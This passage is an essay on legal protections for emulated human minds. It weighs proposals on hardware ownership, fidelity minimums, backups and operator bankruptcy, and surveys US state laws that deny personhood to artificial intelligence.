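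They want to build on neurorights, which are proposed human rights against the misuse of technology that reads or alters brain activity. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and his colleagues, whose work they cite, want to protect mental privacy, personal identity and free will, ensure fair access to mental enhancement, and protect people from biased algorithms. Emulated people would need the privacy right more than anyone. A brain implant records from a small part of the brain, but the company running an emulation (the "substrate operator") could record all of it and use decoding software to read memories and thoughts. If an emulated person controlled a robot body over a wireless link, both the link and the body would create further privacy risks.

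Linssen and Koene suggest that regulations could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, as others own their bodies. Sandberg made a similar suggestion in 2014, and also suggested encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware. Unlike a body, a server is an ordinary asset that its owner can sell or borrow against and a lender can repossess. To give an emulated person the same security that others have in their bodies, the law would have to stop her from losing the hardware even through her own debts, which would make this an unusual kind of ownership.

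Other proposals respond to a market where operators sell emulation at different prices. Customers who could afford only a cheap version might live with mental or physical impairments. Richer customers might think faster than everyone else and use that advantage in business or trading to become richer still. Linssen and Koene therefore suggest a legal minimum for an emulation's fidelity to the original person. They also suggest rules on backups and virus protection, and say all of these could become "human rights"-type laws.

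Backups would protect an emulated person if a disaster struck the data centre. She would also need virus protection, because criminals could infect the operator's system and torture her until someone paid a ransom. Linssen and Koene doubt that security can ever be complete, since attackers improve along with defenders. The most an operator could realistically owe her is a high standard of precaution.

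The fidelity minimum would be harder to write because there are no agreed tests or pass marks yet. It also conflicts with another freedom, as Linssen and Koene note that some people would regard changing their own emulation as a right to mental self-determination. Someone who removed her dyslexia would become less like her original, and her fidelity score would fall. She should presumably be free to do that, but an operator shouldn't be able to offer her a discount for accepting a worse memory.

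They also want clear liability for defects. An operator might be to blame if the upload went wrong, or if running the emulation at too low a fidelity for years damaged the emulated person. She could find this hard to prove if the upload had changed her personality. Tests straight after the upload would help by giving a court a record of her initial condition.

An emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to stop the emulation and destroy the backups, which Linssen and Koene compare to euthanasia. They expect operators to differ on whether to agree, and regulations to allow some choices and forbid others. She would be in a weaker position than most patients, who can at least refuse further treatment. She would need the cooperation of the operator and everyone else who held a backup, because any surviving copy could be started again.

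### When the operator goes bankrupt

Suppose a retired teacher has lived as an emulated person for five years. The company that runs her has 299 other emulated customers on the same servers, and it goes bankrupt. An administrator takes over and has to raise money for the creditors.

Koene's 2011 advice would be to look for a familiar case, but at least two fit this one. When a hospital fails, someone has to move the patients before anyone sells the beds. When an online storage company fails, its customers might get a few weeks to download their files. On Koene's view of the mind, the teacher is much more like a patient, but a court could easily treat her as a file. If it did, the administrator could switch her off to save electricity and sell the servers.

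If the teacher owned the servers, the company could not sell them. But she would still need electricity, cooling, repairs and the operator's software, so owning the servers would not be enough to keep her running if the company closed.

Ownership also works better for someone with a machine to herself. On shared servers, the teacher might own a three-hundredth of the equipment, which she couldn't remove without disrupting the other customers. If the operator regularly moved her between machines, lawmakers would have to decide whether her property moved with her. A right to a certain amount of computing power, binding on any new operator, might protect her better than a right to particular chips.

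Her backups may be on another company's hardware, and owning the servers would give her no claim to them. Whoever bought the backups would have her memories and could start a second teacher, who would remember buying the servers just as clearly. Linssen and Koene's proposal doesn't settle which of the two would own the servers. To avoid this, the law would have to protect the data as well as the hardware, and bar the administrator from selling either. That would also address Koene's worry in 2011 about control of the information that makes up a mind.

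A guaranteed minimum fidelity would stop the administrator from saving money by running the teacher in less detail, but it might not stop the administrator from slowing her down. An emulation can run at almost any speed, and running one at a hundredth of normal speed would take far less computing power. The teacher could still do as well on every test timed by her own clock, but her friends outside would die before she had lived another year. The administrator could even stop her completely without violating her right to a backup. She would also need a right to keep running at roughly ordinary speed.

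Linssen and Koene don't discuss who would pay for the minimum they propose. If an operator went bankrupt, a right to good service would be worth little, and any claim the teacher had for defects would probably join those of the other unpaid creditors. Regulators could make operators pay into a fund in advance, much as banks pay for deposit insurance, to keep customers running until another operator took them on.

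Such a fund would help people who could afford a new operator but needed time to find one. For those with no money, it would only postpone the problem unless the state or a charity paid their bills indefinitely. Whether the teacher could afford a new operator might depend on how the law had treated her upload. She would still have her savings and pension if it regarded her as the same person, but if it regarded the original teacher as dead, her savings would have gone to her heirs.

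### Would competition protect emulated people?

Linssen and Koene hope that competition between operators on fidelity and cost will bring prices down. Competition would also put some operators out of business, so the teacher's safety would depend on being able to move to another. Linssen and Koene recognise that this could be difficult if a model were closely tied to one operator's neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons work. Even in a market with 20 operators, only one might be able to run her. Linssen and Koene warn about such lock-in and monopolies, but they don't propose a remedy. Regulators could require a common format, though that might make it harder for operators to improve their models.

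In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) relies on competition between companies for a different purpose, which is to protect emulated people ("sims") from whoever runs them. He uses Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, only he can supply it, and he is free to withhold it. She becomes less vulnerable if there are more independent suppliers or if the supplier has less freedom to refuse. In the teacher's case, a common format would give her more suppliers, and hardware ownership would limit what any one of them could do to her.

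Chomanski doubts that a central authority would protect sims reliably. Interest groups might capture an agency that licensed the creation of sims, and its officials would have selfish motives. He points to studies that found child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and to the lack of workable ways to measure whether research ethics boards protect volunteers. He makes the same objection to Sandberg's proposal on hardware ownership, because ordinary, self-interested people would have to enforce it.

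In his alternative, sims earn money and use some of it to pay agencies for protection. Rival agencies would have a reason to watch how well sims were treated, since any neglected sim would be a potential customer. Sims might also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes. If emulation preserved personal identity, people could sign up with an agency before they were uploaded.

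This would give the teacher someone to call when her operator failed, provided she could pay. Chomanski assumes that sims can earn an income, so it is least useful to people whose emulations are badly impaired, though they may have the greatest need for protection. For animal emulations, which couldn't make contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same arrangement could help emulated people who were too impaired or poor to hire an agency.

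His evidence also counts against central institutions more than it supports competing ones. He offers no comparable data on private protection and calls his proposals "merely schematic solutions". Agencies would need courts to enforce their contracts, and those courts would be as imperfect as any regulator. His own thought experiment about a device that lets one person change another's personality and moods by remote control raises a further problem. An operator with that much access could make an unhappy customer content to stay, so she would never look for another agency. Competition can keep operators in check only if something else stops them from altering what their customers want.

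### Laws that already deny personhood to AI

The Carboncopies Foundation wants people to settle these questions before the technology matures. According to its newsletter, it began work on an Ethics Framework partly because people had often considered the ethics of AI only after deploying it. The framework has four themes: personal identity, moral status, fair access, and safety and oversight. The foundation describes it as a "living document" and invites comments from lawyers and philosophers. The published outline calls for governance that keeps emulation from serving only "a privileged few", but does not list specific legal rights.

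Several American states have passed laws on legal personhood, mostly with animals, rivers and chatbots in mind. The first was Idaho's *Personhood Status* (2022), a section of the state code under which artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The section defines neither term. An emulated person could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, because engineers copied it from a human brain rather than designing it. She could add that she was a person before her upload and so isn't asking Idaho to grant her personhood. A court could just as reasonably answer that the original woman is dead and that a program running on a computer is artificial.

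Utah's legislators closed off the second of those arguments. *Legal Personhood* (2024), a chapter of the Utah Code, forbids courts and other public bodies to grant or "recognize" legal personhood for artificial intelligence or an inanimate object. The last item on its list of exclusions covers members of a "taxonomic domain", a category for living organisms, that are not human beings. The chapter defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. An emulation with no living body would struggle to meet that definition, but it probably belongs to no taxonomic domain either, so the last item would not apply. The chapter therefore excludes an emulation only if it counts as artificial intelligence or an inanimate object, and neither term is defined.

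The Utah law's history points towards exclusion. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, quotes the bill's sponsor as saying, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." Liebman points out that this is not quite accurate, because corporations remain legal persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

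Tennessee's wording is much harder for an emulated person to escape. According to a summary on the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2025), the state's law now excludes from the term "person" artificial intelligence as well as "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". The law took effect on 23 April 2026, according to *Tennessee*, the law firm Orrick's guide to the state's AI legislation. An emulated person might say that she is someone the software sustains, not the software itself, but a judge would have to read the text very loosely to agree.

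In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, Representative Michele Reneau said the bill would protect rights that belong to humans and not to "databases, computers, or artificial intelligence". The sponsors don't seem to have considered someone who spent 70 years as a human being in Tennessee before her upload, and who doesn't fit clearly into either category.

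North Dakota's legislators took a milder approach in *House Bill No. 1361*, which excludes artificial intelligence and inanimate objects from the general definition of "person" in the state's code. Liebman notes that they dropped an earlier version's outright ban on granting personhood, which leaves more room for a later law that covers emulated people specifically.

A bill in Ohio, still pending in June 2026, would go further than any of these. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) defines AI to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which describes a brain emulation well. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that AI systems could not own property, marry or hold a leading position in a company. That would rule out Linssen and Koene's proposal on hardware. Elsewhere, a company might own the teacher's servers and sign contracts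 for her, since companies can still be legal persons. But its directors would then control the hardware that keeps her alive, and in Ohio she couldn't be a director.

Other parts of Linssen and Koene's plan could work even where an emulation isn't a legal person. Cruelty laws protect animals, which aren't legal persons, by imposing duties on people. A state could similarly require operators to maintain minimum fidelity, make backups and guard against viruses. Inspectors or prosecutors would have to enforce those duties, since the emulated person probably couldn't sue. She also couldn't own her hardware or hire one of Chomanski's agencies in her own name.

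Legislators can repeal these laws but are not required to reconsider them. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills, none of which has an expiry date or provides for scientific review. It recommends a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the US National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Under a ten-year limit, the first emulated person could face a long wait if they woke just after a renewal. A review that began when researchers first validated an emulation of a mammal's brain would give legislators a chance to act before the first human emulation.
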